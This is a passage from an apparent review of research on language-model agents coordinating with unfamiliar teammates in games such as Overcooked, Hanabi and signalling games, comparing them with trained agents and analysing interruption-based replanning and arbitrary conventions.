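Rescaling makes the results add up to 1. The likelihood $p(a'_l \mid \psi)$ is the probability of the observed move if the teammate were carrying out skill $\psi$. The agent doesn't know how its teammate moves, so it estimates this probability with its own controller. A teammate that takes an unusual route to the sink may therefore seem to be going somewhere else.

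To decide whether to interrupt, the agent takes $\hat\psi$, the skill it considered most likely before the latest move, and calculates how well that skill explains the recent moves, up to a maximum of ten:

$$\ell_t = \prod_{l} p(a'_l \mid \hat\psi)$$

It stops what it is doing and replans only if all of these conditions hold:

$$\ell_t < 0.04 \;\wedge\; b_{t-1}(\hat\psi) \geq 0.65 \;\wedge\; \hat\psi \text{ stable} \;\wedge\; \text{mid-skill} \;\wedge\; \text{no recent interruption}$$

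The agent treats $\hat\psi$ as stable once it has stayed the same for three updates. After an interruption, the agent waits six steps before allowing another. Goel and colleagues added these conditions to make the agent less likely to react to a single odd move or an unsettled belief. The agent runs the test before updating its belief because the update might switch to a skill that explains the new move, which would hide the contradiction.

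### An example with two skills

Suppose the teammate is either washing plates or chopping meat, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.5. The agent itself is on its way to chop meat. Each step towards the sink has a likelihood of 0.8 if the teammate is washing and 0.2 if it is chopping. After three such steps, the probability of washing is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^3}{0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5 \times 0.2^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.520} \approx 0.98$$

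Then the teammate turns round and heads for the chopping board, which reverses the two likelihoods.

| Teammate's move | Belief in washing | Belief in chopping | $\ell$ for washing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1. Towards the sink | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 2. Towards the sink | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| 3. Towards the sink | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 4. Towards the board | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 5. Towards the board | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
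| 6. Towards the board | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| 7. Towards the board | 0.20 | 0.80 | – |

The teammate's first step towards the board doesn't interrupt the agent. The second brings $\ell$ below 0.04, so the agent stops and requests a new plan from the language model. But the updated belief still gives washing a probability of 0.80, and it doesn't favour chopping until the seventh move. The prompt includes the 0.80 figure, so the model might choose to chop meat again, just as the teammate arrives to do the same. The prompt also describes the teammate's position and direction, so a capable model could detect the change anyway.

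The test also becomes more sensitive the longer a skill lasts, because $\ell$ shrinks even when the teammate behaves as expected. After eight steps towards the sink, a single step the other way would lower $\ell$ to 0.03 and trigger an interruption, so the extra conditions do not always prevent a reaction to one odd move.

### What the interruptions changed

Goel and colleagues tested the agent in Burrito, where the players wash plates, boil rice, chop and grill fillings, and assemble burritos. Its teammates were the same 12 that ProAgent and Hypothetical Minds had faced, in three groups with preferences for logistics (plating and washing), cooking, or sourcing ingredients. Besides reward, the researchers used four measures:

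- The belief-action gap is the share of decisions in which the agent has correctly identified the teammate's skill but picks or continues a skill that doesn't complement it.
- Recovery is the share of contradictions after which the agent takes up a complementary skill within three steps.
- The duplicate-skill rate is how often both players pursue the same skill.
- Replans per episode counts the interruptions.

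The term "belief-action gap" has other uses. Sobotka and colleagues apply it to beliefs decoded from inside a model, and *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies it to beliefs about the state of a grid world.

The researchers wrote a fixed table of which skills complement each other. The table does not change with the state of the kitchen, so washing plates always counts as complementing chopping meat, even when there are already plenty of clean plates.

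The next table compares the agent with and without interruptions. Goel and colleagues label the version without interruptions "ProAgent" in their main results, but their appendix shows that the figures are for BayesBeliefAgent with interruption switched off. The table is therefore a cleaner test of interruption than a comparison with ProAgent would be.

| Measure | Open: with | Open: without | Ring: with | Ring: without | Forced: with | Forced: without |
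|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct estimate of teammate's skill | 79% | 78% | 71% | 71% | 61% | 60% |
| Belief-action gap | 20% | 41% | 28% | 38% | 42% | 47% |
| Recovery within three steps | 66% | 39% | 54% | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Duplicate skills | 15% | 30% | 23% | 30% | 37% | 41% |

Interruption halved the gap in the open kitchen but barely changed how well the agent identified its teammate's skill. This is the clearest evidence from a cooking game that responding to a teammate is a separate problem from predicting it.

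The rewards are less clear-cut. The table compares the researchers' adaptation of ProAgent with four versions of their own agent, all using GPT-4o.

| Kitchen and teammates | ProAgent | No belief | Belief in prompt only | Interruption only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open, logistics | 732 | 1,080 | 1,190 | 1,405 | 1,533 |
| Open, cooking | 388 | 274 | 263 | 305 | 337 |
| Open, sourcing | 549 | 1,015 | 1,110 | 1,325 | 1,420 |
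| Ring, logistics | 313 | 212 | 566 | 610 | 663 |
| Ring, cooking | 161 | 215 | 264 | 225 | 231 |
| Ring, sourcing | 271 | 607 | 439 | 475 | 506 |
| Forced, average | 3 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 14 |

In the open kitchen, BayesBeliefAgent scored about twice as much as ProAgent or more with two of the three groups of teammates, but much of that lead did not come from tracking the teammate. With sourcing teammates, the version of BayesBeliefAgent without any belief already scored 1,015, compared with ProAgent's 549. One difference is that this adaptation of ProAgent had to reply with a single action and no explanation, whereas BayesBeliefAgent first wrote down the teammate's likely role and next action. In the original ProAgent experiments, writing an analysis before the plan accounted for most of the gain, so the adaptation may have been considerably weaker than the original design.

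Using the belief to interrupt generally helped more than putting it in the prompt. When the version with the belief in its prompt could also interrupt, reward rose by 343 points with logistics teammates in the open kitchen and by 310 with sourcing teammates. In the other five comparisons, counting the forced kitchen as one, the confidence interval for the change in reward included zero.

These gains are surprisingly large for so few interruptions. With logistics teammates in the open kitchen, the agent interrupted itself only twice in a 2,400-step episode, yet the belief-action gap fell from 43% to 17%. Skills time out after 30 steps, so the agent would make at least 80 choices per episode, and two interruptions can directly correct only a few of them. They might also have broken up a bad routine that would otherwise have continued for many steps, but Goel and colleagues did not trace how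 the interruptions reduced the gap.

### Replanning often or selectively

An alternative is to replan more often. Goel and colleagues tested the same agent with three simpler ways to trigger replanning: every ten steps, whenever the teammate finished a skill or held a relevant item, and by asking a second language model whether to replan. The table gives averages over the six combinations of teammate and kitchen (open or ring).

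| Trigger | Reward | Replans per episode |
|---|---:|---:|
| Contradiction of a stable belief | 782 | 4 |
| Every ten steps | 788 | 51 |
| Finished skill or held item | 745 | 107 |
| Second language model | 794 | 94 |

The simple triggers earned about the same reward as BayesBeliefAgent, but two of them needed around 100 replans per episode, and up to 169 with logistics teammates in the open kitchen. BayesBeliefAgent's advantage is that it replans less often. Each replan requires a call to the language model, and a real-time agent may not have time for a hundred extra calls. Where calls are cheap and fast, a timer appears to work as well, and it doesn't need a list of the teammate's possible skills or estimates of how the teammate would carry them out.

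The researchers also varied the thresholds with logistics teammates in the open kitchen. Lowering the limit on $\ell$ from 0.04 to 0.02 cut replans from 2.0 to 0.8 per episode and reward from 1,533 to 1,450. Raising it to 0.06 gave 5.6 replans and a reward of 1,490. Rewards had a standard deviation of about 410, so none of the reward differences is meaningful.

### Where selective replanning helped little

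In the forced kitchen, the agent scored 14 points on average with interruption and 11 without. Goel and colleagues blame the language model's weak planning. The layout may also leave the agent few useful alternatives. If it can reach only half of the equipment, it may have no better job to switch to even when it recognizes that its teammate has changed jobs.

With cooking teammates in the ring kitchen, interruption lowered the average reward from 264 to 231. The belief-action gap fell from 37% to 32%, but that difference could be due to chance. The agent identified these teammates' skills less accurately, at 68%, and it interrupted itself 7.5 times per episode. An interruption based on a wrong estimate can make the agent abandon a useful job.

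Switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 didn't consistently help either. It improved both the reward and the gap in three of the six open and ring settings and worsened both in the other three. The teammates kept the same preferences throughout each episode. Goel and colleagues leave for future work any tests with people who change strategy partway through.

### When better predictions do not raise the score

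Giving an agent the correct prediction is one way to find out why it predicts well but scores no better. GPT-5.4 chose much better actions when it was given the opponent's true expectation, so its main weakness was inferring that expectation. LLAMA-3 lost points even when it knew the opponent's next move, so its main weakness was choosing a response. In a kitchen task, researchers would also have to vary when the agent can act on the prediction, because even a perfect prediction may arrive too late if the agent can replan only at the end of a skill.

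An agent that must finish its current skill before responding to a teammate responds later when skills are longer. If the teammate changes course at a random moment during a 30-step skill, the agent continues for another 15 steps on average. For an eight-step skill, the average delay is four steps. Being able to interrupt a skill should therefore matter less in a small kitchen such as Cramped Room, where ProAgent gained 20 points from explicit predictions, than in a large one with longer jobs.

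Even a prompt and sensible response may not raise the reward. Interruption clearly reduced the belief-action gap in five of the seven comparisons but clearly raised the reward in only two. With cooking teammates in the open kitchen, for example, the gap fell from 39% to 24%, but the 74-point gain in reward was well within chance. The agent was duplicating less of its teammate's work, but the job it took instead may not have been the one delaying the next burrito.

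## Language-model agents and trained agents with the same teammates

In Overcooked, language-model agents have matched or beaten several kinds of trained agent when paired with the same unfamiliar teammates. The language-model agents did much worse in a kitchen where they had to find out which recipes their teammate could make. These tests mostly used older trained agents, and none included cross-environment cooperation, CECP or state blocking.

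### Trained agents as teammates

Zhang and colleagues entered ProAgent in a tournament with five trained methods: self-play, fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy training, COLE and population-based training. In population-based training, a group of agents learns by playing in random pairs, and the weakest drop out. They combined the six methods into 36 pairs and ran five episodes per pair on each standard layout. Every method played in both seats, Player 0 and Player 1, which have different starting positions. The table compares ProAgent with the trained method that had the highest average in each seat.

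| Layout | ProAgent, Player 0 | Best trained, Player 0 | ProAgent, Player 1 | Best trained, Player 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 197.3 ± 6.1 | 196.3 ± 16.8 | 194.2 ± 10.5 | 196.0 ± 11.9 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 228.7 ± 23.0 | 201.3 ± 34.5 | 229.8 ± 21.9 | 184.0 ± 41.8 |
| Coordination Ring | 175.3 ± 29.0 | 168.8 ± 26.1 | 183.0 ± 31.7 | 159.3 ± 25.3 |
| Forced Coordination | 49.7 ± 33.1 | 44.7 ± 36.4 | 31.0 ± 33.9 | 61.7 ± 46.0 |
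| Counter Circuit | 126.3 ± 32.3 | 95.5 ± 25.2 | 128.5 ± 28.1 | 100.8 ± 31.1 |

ProAgent led in every layout as Player 0, but its leads in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Forced Coordination were small compared with the spread in scores. Its lead was much clearer in Asymmetric Advantages and Counter Circuit, where it led by 27 to 46 points as either player. COLE was the strongest trained method in Counter Circuit, but no trained method came second in every layout.

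As Player 1 in Forced Coordination, ProAgent scored 31.0, below population-based training (61.7), COLE (57.3), maximum-entropy training (39.3) and fictitious co-play (32.2). Zhang and colleagues mention only the loss to population-based training. The spreads are about as large as the scores, so five episodes per pair are too few to rank the methods here.

The Forced Coordination scores are also inconsistent. Every game has one Player 0 and one Player 1, so the average over all six methods should be the same for both seats. The two averages agree to within a point in Cramped Room, Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, but they are 27 for Player 0 and 42 for Player 1 in Forced Coordination, and 189 and 180 in Asymmetric Advantages. In those two layouts, the scores for the two seats probably don't come from the same complete set of games.

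It is also unclear which teammates each average covers. Zhang and colleagues describe it as a method's average with all the others, which would give each method different teammates. ProAgent would then have played only with trained agents, while each trained agent would also have played with ProAgent. But 36 pairs must include each method paired with a copy of itself, and the decimals of all 60 averages fit dividing by six teammates, not five. If games between copies count, the trained agents' averages include a kind of game that self-play prepares them for.

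Jing and colleagues later reran the same methods alongside DTPAgent, which simulates the rest of the game before each move. They averaged results over 50 episodes and used trained agents that COLE's developers had released. ProAgent and DTPAgent ran on the small model Qwen2.5-7B. DTPAgent generally scored highest, both with human proxies and with the other agents as teammates, and led by a large margin in Forced Coordination as Player 0.

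Both agents use the same model, so this is a reasonable test of the two designs, although DTPAgent makes far more model calls. The comparison with trained agents is less even. If DTPAgent kept its stored examples between episodes, as in the published algorithm, it had already met its teammates before most of the 50 episodes.

### Human proxies as teammates

Zhang and colleagues also paired ProAgent with five behaviour-cloned models of human players. ProAgent outscored the trained agents on four of the five layouts, and its average score was more than 10% higher than the strongest earlier method's. Switching starting positions made little difference to ProAgent, but in the asymmetric layouts the trained agents did better from the left than from the right.

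Agashe, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Coordination*, ran a similar test with GPT-4-turbo, using a scaffold that gives the model the rules and a list of possible skills but no worked examples. They compared it with the agent that Carroll and colleagues had trained with a human model, and with HSP, which trains with teammates that have random preferences for subtasks. The table gives each agent's scores with human proxies from the two starting positions, along with Jing and colleagues' results for DTPAgent from a separate experiment.

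| Layout | Trained with human model | HSP | GPT-4-turbo | DTPAgent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cramped Room | 156 / 164 | – | 160 / 160 | 169 / 172 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 73 / 179 | 300 / 217 | 180 / 200 | 219 / 206 |
| Coordination Ring | 126 / 130 | 160 / 161 | 160 / 140 | 98 / 132 |
| Forced Coordination | 59 / 77 | – | 120 / 80 | 108 / 54 |
| Counter Circuit | 70 / 58 | 107 / 107 | 140 / 100 | 117 / 120 |

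GPT-4-turbo beat the agent trained with the human model in nine of the ten comparisons. But Agashe and colleagues could afford only one game from each position, and in three of the nine the lead was smaller than the value of one soup. Several of the larger leads came from Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, where the proxies resemble people least. HSP scored much higher than GPT-4-turbo in Asymmetric Advantages and about the same elsewhere.

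When paired with copies of themselves, the trained agents still outscored GPT-4-turbo on two of the five layouts. Population-based training scored 217 in Cramped Room, compared with GPT-4-turbo's 173, and self-play scored 191 in Coordination Ring, compared with 140. GPT-4-turbo had the highest score on the other three. It lost less than a self-play agent does when the teammate changed, but its results with proxies don't show that it had mastered the game.

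### A card game with hidden information

Hanabi is a harder test of this robustness because players depend on each other's hints. Agashe and colleagues compared GPT-4-turbo with the Simplified Action Decoder, a strong agent trained in self-play. The unfamiliar teammates were trained with off-belief learning, which teaches agents to give hints that need no private code. The table shows average scores over three games, out of a maximum of 25.

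| Agent | With its own copy | With first unfamiliar teammate | With second unfamiliar teammate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.7 ± 0.5 | 11.3 ± 4.0 | 8.0 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 13.7 ± 0.3 | 15.0 ± 2.9 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |

GPT-4-turbo played about as well with unfamiliar teammates as with a copy of itself, while the trained agent's score fell by more than half. But with the first unfamiliar teammate, the difference between the two agents is within the margin of error. The trained agent also learned through self-play, and self-play agents are the most likely to fail with unfamiliar teammates. Hu and colleagues had already used other-play to train agents that averaged 22.07 in cross-play between separate runs. Those agents played with different teammates, but their score suggests that a better trained agent could have outscored GPT-4-turbo by a wide margin.

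Reasoning about the teammate helped GPT-4-turbo here. In a separate run where its teammate was a copy of itself, it scored 13.3 when it first wrote an interpretation of the teammate's actions, and 10.3 when it skipped that step. When the check on its chosen action was also removed, the score fell to 4.3 and the team lost all its lives in every game. Agashe and colleagues did not try the interpretation step in Overcooked because they expected too little benefit to justify the extra delay and cost.

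### Teammates that adapt

The teammates in most of these tests follow a fixed policy, but Biswas and colleagues used teammates that adjust to the agent during a series of games. They first trained these teammates to work with scripted cooks, each of which makes only one recipe. They then stopped training these teammates and used them to train a new agent, NestRL. For comparison, they built a version of ProAgent on GPT-6.1 and gave it a summary of its earlier episodes with the same teammate.

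In the first kitchen, every teammate could make all three salads. ProAgent succeeded in 89% of episodes and NestRL in 82%. Five other trained methods succeeded in 35% to 56% of episodes after training with the scripted cooks, and in 68% to 92% after training with adaptive teammates. ProAgent could choose a salad and let the teammate follow, so it had little need to learn about the teammate.

The second kitchen had six salad recipes, and each teammate could make only two of them. The agent was not told which two. ProAgent's success rate fell to 33%, while NestRL's was 77%. NestRL often picked up one ingredient and held it to see how the teammate reacted. When the teammate could not use that ingredient, NestRL switched to a suitable recipe in 61% of cases.

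ProAgent's success rate in the second kitchen rose with experience, from 16% in the first episode with a teammate to 46% in the fifth. With scripted teammates, whose recipe was obvious from their behaviour, ProAgent succeeded every time in both kitchens. It was therefore weak at finding out what an adaptive teammate could do, and it needed several games to make up for this.

NestRL had an advantage in this test because its training and test teammates came from the same procedure with different random seeds. The other trained methods, which had practised only with scripted cooks, scored between 28% and 41% in the second kitchen, about the same as ProAgent. Practising with teammates like those in the test mattered more than using a language model. Biswas and colleagues also had 25 people play with NestRL and another trained agent, but not with ProAgent.

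### Teams of copies in a larger world

In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in Alem, a survival game in which three players explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. The players can message each other. Some tasks need two or three players to act in the same time step, and others need one player to finish what another has started within a short window. Harder settings shorten these windows and more often require all three players.

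Each language-model team consisted of three copies of the same model. The trained agents had 100 million or one billion steps of training. The table shows the percentage of the maximum reward that each team earned.

| Team | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.1 | 18.6 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.1 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Average of 13 language models | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Trained agents, 100 million steps | 15.1 | 14.2 | 9.4 |
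| Trained agents, one billion steps | 21.4 | 19.9 | 15.3 |
| Three people | 26.6 | – | 22.1 |

The human players were three of the researchers, who played one session on each of two settings. On Hard, they reached 22.1% after only 455 of the 10,000 available steps, so more time would probably have raised their score.

The language models' scores varied widely around their average of about 6%. On Hard, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 17.5% of the reward for coordinated tasks, about the same as the longer-trained agents (17.6%), while Llama 3.1 8B earned less than 1%. GPT-5.4 earned only 4.2%, even though it ranked second to Gemini among the language models at every setting on tasks that need no coordination. Google and OpenAI have both released newer models since.

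When Tessera and colleagues removed messages, Gemini's score for coordinated tasks on Hard fell from 17.5% to 5.3%. The Overcooked games above are silent, so language models can't use messages to coordinate in them.

The two approaches also failed at different tasks. Joint building projects require the players to collect materials, make the right tools and meet at one place. The agents with a billion steps of training earned none of the available reward for these projects. Gemini earned 7%, and no other language model earned more than 2%. General knowledge may help a language model with a long sequence of steps that a trained agent is unlikely to find by trial and error.

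Alem compares how well complete teams perform. The trained agents played with the teammates they had trained with, and each language model played with copies of itself, so the results provide little evidence about how either kind of agent would play with unfamiliar teammates.

### What each kind of test teammate can show

Trained agents are easy to test with and can play thousands of identical games. But they have their own conventions and faults, so a low score may be due to the teammate. In Forced Coordination, for example, the fictitious co-play agent failed to load the pot for ProAgent. Success with such teammates shows that an agent can work around rigid habits, which is only part of working with people.

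Human proxies test whether an agent can cope with a slow, clumsy teammate, but not whether a person would come to understand the agent.

*ZSC-Eval* (2023) describes a more systematic way to choose test teammates. Its developers train candidates with rewards for particular kinds of behaviour, then select those that call for different best responses. For example, the set would include both a cook who prefers to handle onions and one who prefers to deliver soup if the agent has to play differently with each. Testing with these teammates can reveal gaps that testing with a few similar trained agents would miss, but only for preferences that the developers thought to reward.

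The toolkit also measures how close an agent comes to the best possible result with each teammate:

$$\text{best-response proximity} = \frac{J(\pi, \pi')}{J(\text{BR}(\pi'), \pi')}$$

Here $\text{BR}(\pi')$ is the best response to teammate $\pi'$. Suppose an agent scores 60 points with a slow teammate, when the best response would score 75, and 150 with a fast teammate, when the best response would score 250. Its raw score is higher with the fast teammate, but its proximity is lower, at 0.6 compared with 0.8 for the slow one. None of the comparisons above includes this ratio, which would have helped separate an agent's own faults from those of its teammates in ProAgent's tournament.

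Testing whether an agent is useful to people requires real people, who adapt, get frustrated and sometimes stand still. They also play in real time, which is a serious problem for a language model.

### Playing with people in real time

A simulated game can pause until a language model replies, but a person keeps moving. *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a version of Overcooked that runs at about three moves per second. A language model accessed over the internet can take seconds to minutes to reply.

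Their agent has three parts. GPT-3.5 interprets what the person says and writes replies, a smaller model, Llama 2 13B, chooses a skill, and a script carries it out. If the person says "chop 3 tomatoes" and later "one more", GPT-3.5 works out that "one" means another chopped tomato. While it does this, the smaller model can act on the person's original words, so the agent doesn't have to stand still.

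People scored about 50% more with this agent than with versions that lacked one of its parts, and they also preferred it. It responded about ten times faster than the best alternative. The developers had given it 21 scripted skills and fixed values for how useful each one is in a given situation, so some of its good decisions come from those scripts and values. People could also tell the agent what to do, which made its task easier than if it had to infer their intentions from their moves.

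In *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework*, Shao Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed the conversation and had the agent work out for itself how to help. Each time step in their burger kitchen lasts a quarter of a second, so a reply that takes five seconds arrives 20 steps late, the time a soup takes to cook in standard Overcooked.

In the first test, language models each controlled a cook directly, with no teammate, and all of them scored lower than a simple rule-based program. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters replied quickly but seldom chose useful actions. Reasoning models, which write long analyses before they answer, were so slow that they scored lower than many smaller models.

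DPT-Agent keeps a rule-based program playing while a language model runs in the background. The model describes the teammate's habits and plans, reviews what has gone wrong, and writes short pieces of code that change the program's priorities. If no new code arrives, the program keeps using its usual rules.

Shao Zhang and colleagues then recruited university students and kept results from 68 of them, 36 on one map and 32 on the other. Each student played two games with each of four agents, all of which used GPT-4o-mini and the rule-based program. ReAct reasons before it acts, and Reflexion also reviews its mistakes. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

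| Agent | First map | Second map |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReAct | 99.0 ± 9.9 | 115.0 ± 9.3 |
| Reflexion | 97.8 ± 7.2 | 119.7 ± 10.5 |
| DPT-Agent without a model of the person | 103.2 ± 7.1 | 152.0 ± 8.1 |
| Full DPT-Agent | 111.5 ± 5.4 | 160.6 ± 8.0 |

Both versions of DPT-Agent were far ahead of the alternatives on the second map, but on the first map the differences were small compared with the standard errors. Modelling the person added only eight or nine points on each map, which is about the size of the standard errors, though Shao Zhang and colleagues call the gain significant. The students ranked the full agent first on the first map, but on the second they preferred the version that did not model them.

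The pattern is similar with scripted teammates. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, scored −43 with ReAct and 66 with DPT-Agent without the teammate model. Scores can be negative because the game deducts points for missed orders. Across 17 language models, letting the rule-based program play while the language model reasons raised the average score much more than modelling the teammate did. Adding the teammate model raised the average only from 44.2 to 46.6, and lowered the scores of seven language models.

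Neither of these studies with people included a trained agent. The human studies of CECP and state blocking included no language-model agent and used different kitchens and scoring, so together the studies cannot show which approach gives people the better teammate.

### What each approach costs

A trained agent needs most of its computation before its first game. Developers usually train a separate agent for each layout, and if they use a population method, they must also train its teammates. In Alem, a billion steps of training take less than two days on a single graphics processor. After training, the agent chooses moves quickly and with little computation, but it may need retraining for a new kitchen.

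A language-model agent can start playing in a new kitchen without training, but every decision takes time and money. This limits the agents and has also limited how much they have been tested. Agashe and colleagues played single games with GPT-4-turbo because of the time and cost, and Tessera and colleagues gave Gemini and GPT-5.4 half as many runs as the open models. The experiments on DPT-Agent used about 750 hours of GPU time and $735 in calls to outside models.

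Language models also still seem to need hand-written skills. When Biswas and colleagues let language models choose individual moves, the agents often failed at jobs that need no teammate, such as preparing an ingredient. A fairer comparison would give the trained agents the same skills, or count the work of writing them as part of the effort of building the language-model agents.

A language model may also have been trained on material about the game, so the task may be familiar to the agent even when its teammate is new. Carroll and colleagues published their version of Overcooked in 2019, and the training data of later models may include its code, papers about it or advice on how to play.

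Tessera and colleagues checked for this in Alem, which builds on an existing game called Craftax. They gave Gemma 4 31B the full Craftax rules but left out Alem's coordination rules and the cues that mark joint tasks. It earned 0.7% of the reward for coordinated tasks on Hard, compared with 8.8% with that information. Knowledge of the older game therefore explains little of its coordination score. None of the Overcooked comparisons above includes a similar check.

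## Unfamiliar teammates that are also language models

A language-model agent that has never practised a task has had no chance to learn a private convention with a copy of itself, but it can still invent one during play. If two signals would work equally well, the model has to pick one, and its teammate may assume the other. Hayler and colleagues measured how often this happens in small games where little else can go wrong. They used no scaffold like ProAgent's, because independent developers are unlikely to share one. In the prompts, they told the agent that it would meet independently developed teammates and asked it to play in a way that works well with them.

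### Cat and Dog

In the game Cat and Dog, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and a wall hides the animal from Bob. Alice can end the game to gain 1 point, or remove the wall and lose 5 points. She can also signal to Bob with a light bulb on his side, by turning it on or leaving it off, without losing any points. Bob then guesses the animal or stops to gain half a point. The pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one.

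Removing the wall gives a certain 5 points, because Bob sees the animal and guesses correctly. If Alice uses the light instead, and $p$ is the probability that Bob reads the signal as she means it, the pair's average return is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

This is more than 5 only if $p$ is above 75%. The rules don't link the light to either animal, so two strangers have no reason to expect better than an even chance, which gives an average of zero. Removing the wall is therefore the safe choice for strangers, like the 0.9 lever in Hu and colleagues' lever game.

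Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, consistently turned on the light for a cat. It wrote that neither code was better, but argued that an action usually goes with the first option. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called the opposite code natural and took the light to mean a dog. It did not consider stopping for half a point. Gemini's habit worked well with another copy of Gemini, but Gemini and GPT-5.2 misread each other when they played together.

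Some models had no consistent code. When Hayler and colleagues asked each model for the same move 100 times, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light for both animals, so Bob could not use it to tell the animals apart. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, played the safe strategy. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they stopped the game if the light was their only clue.

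Telling a model that its teammate was an identical copy made it do worse. GPT-5.2 went from removing the wall in about 75% of cases to about 5%, and then turned on the light whichever animal it saw. A model with a settled idea of the natural code could use the fact that its teammate was a copy to earn the full 10 points.

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 also played nine games with copies of themselves. In one, two players must pass each other in a narrow tunnel, and in another, they must cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it too long. Hayler and colleagues report high failure rates in seven of the nine games, where a failure is a score at or below a threshold set for each game. In those seven games, Grok's failure rates ranged from 4% to 53%, and GPT-5.2's from 9% to 22%. The researchers set a strict standard because the games are so simple that a reliable agent should almost never fail.

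### Programs written in one attempt

A language model can also write a program that plays the whole game, instead of being called for each move. Hayler and colleagues had five models write programs for both players in each game. The table gives the average score when the two players came from the same program, from two programs by the same model, and from programs by different models.

| Game | Same program | Same model, separate programs | Different models |
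|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cat and Dog | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| Ten rounds of signalling | 96.3 | 76.2 | 25.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetrical version | 9.9 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Narrow tunnel | −11.5 | −24.2 | −21.8 |

In most of these games, the programs did well when paired with themselves and much worse with others, the same pattern that self-play produces in trained agents. Programs from the same model could also fail to coordinate. Claude Opus 4.5's Cat and Dog programs, for example, averaged 9.2 with themselves and −7.5 with each other.

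Many programs based their codes on alphabetical order, in which cat comes before dog. Some treated "light on" as the first option and matched it to the cat. Others treated off and on as 0 and 1, so they matched the cat to "light off". Alphabetical order also depends on the language of the instructions, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The ten-round game is a repeated version of Cat and Dog with different labels. Players see their earlier rewards, so they can change a code that isn't working. Even so, programs from different models averaged 25.5 points, about half the 50 they would have earned by revealing the answer every round.

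### Newer models and longer reasoning

A more capable model might detect that its signal is ambiguous, so Hayler and colleagues tested three newer models, varying how much each reasoned before answering. The table shows how often each model removed the wall as Alice.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
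| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 a lot, but GPT-5.6 Sol signalled about 90% of the time even at high effort. The older GPT-5.2 had removed the wall much more often. With GPT-5 mini, a smaller model, more reasoning lowered the average score from 3.2 to 0.9. Its longer analyses more often relied on a shared convention that did not exist. Grok 4.1 Fast also scored lower with more reasoning, but the differences were within the margin of error.

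The table shows Alice's choices but not the pair's scores, so a model that signals could still score well with a teammate that happens to use the same code. Newer versions don't always signal more. In a later test with four models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 in all 20 games it played as Alice, so it apparently removed the wall every time, whereas Gemini 3 Pro had relied on the light.

### When the wording helps and when it misleads

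Most reinforcement learning agents receive a game's actions as interchangeable numbers. A language model also receives the actions' names, which can suggest the same convention to two models that have never played together.

In the symmetrical version of Tiny Hanabi, each player has a card numbered 1 or 2, and the first player's choice of action A, B or C also serves as a signal. Action B guarantees 8 points if the teammate responds sensibly. The first player can instead use A to signal one card and C to signal the other, which earns 10 points, but only if both players follow the same code. Most programs matched A to card 1 and C to card 2, and programs from different models averaged 9.5. An agent that ignored the names would have no way to choose between the two possible codes and would have to accept 8 points.

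In the game Hint-Guess, two players hold cards with two features each, such as a number and a letter. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows one of its own cards as a clue. Suppose the guesser holds 1A and 2B, the hinter holds 1A and 3C, and the target is 2B. The hinter should show 3C, even though it has nothing in common with 2B. The guesser can work out that the target is 2B, because the hinter would have shown 1A if the target were 1A.

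Models that chose each move as they played used this kind of reasoning without training and matched the human average in the game. In a test, four models gave the hint a person would give in every game of three types, including games like this example, and 94% of the time in the hardest type, which combines partial similarity with exclusion. Programs written in advance did badly at Hint-Guess because they mostly relied on alphabetical order or card position.

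Names can also lead agents away from the best solution. In the original Tiny Hanabi, the only code that scores 10 every time pairs A with card 2 and C with card 1. Some programs used that code and others used the alphabetical one, so programs from different models averaged only 6.5. In another game, players could meet at a lever worth 1.01 points or at one marked with a big red arrow. Either lever would have worked if both models had chosen it, but Claude Opus 4.5 chose the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever worth 1.01.

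Changes that don't affect the payoffs can also change how models play. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "light on" and "light off" with red and blue lights, GPT models removed the wall more often. When they translated the game into German, Qwen3-14B more often ended the game for 1 point.

### A shared rule against arbitrary conventions

Hayler and colleagues propose that developers agree on a short text of general principles, which they call a coordination-friendly definition, and include it in every agent's prompt. The text serves a similar purpose to a shared learning algorithm in zero-shot coordination, since developers can agree on it before they know which game their agents will play.

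Their hand-written version tells the agent to avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention. It has the agent check whether an equivalent signal could replace the one it plans to use, and whether two symmetrical players could swap roles. This is roughly the idea behind other-play, written as an instruction.

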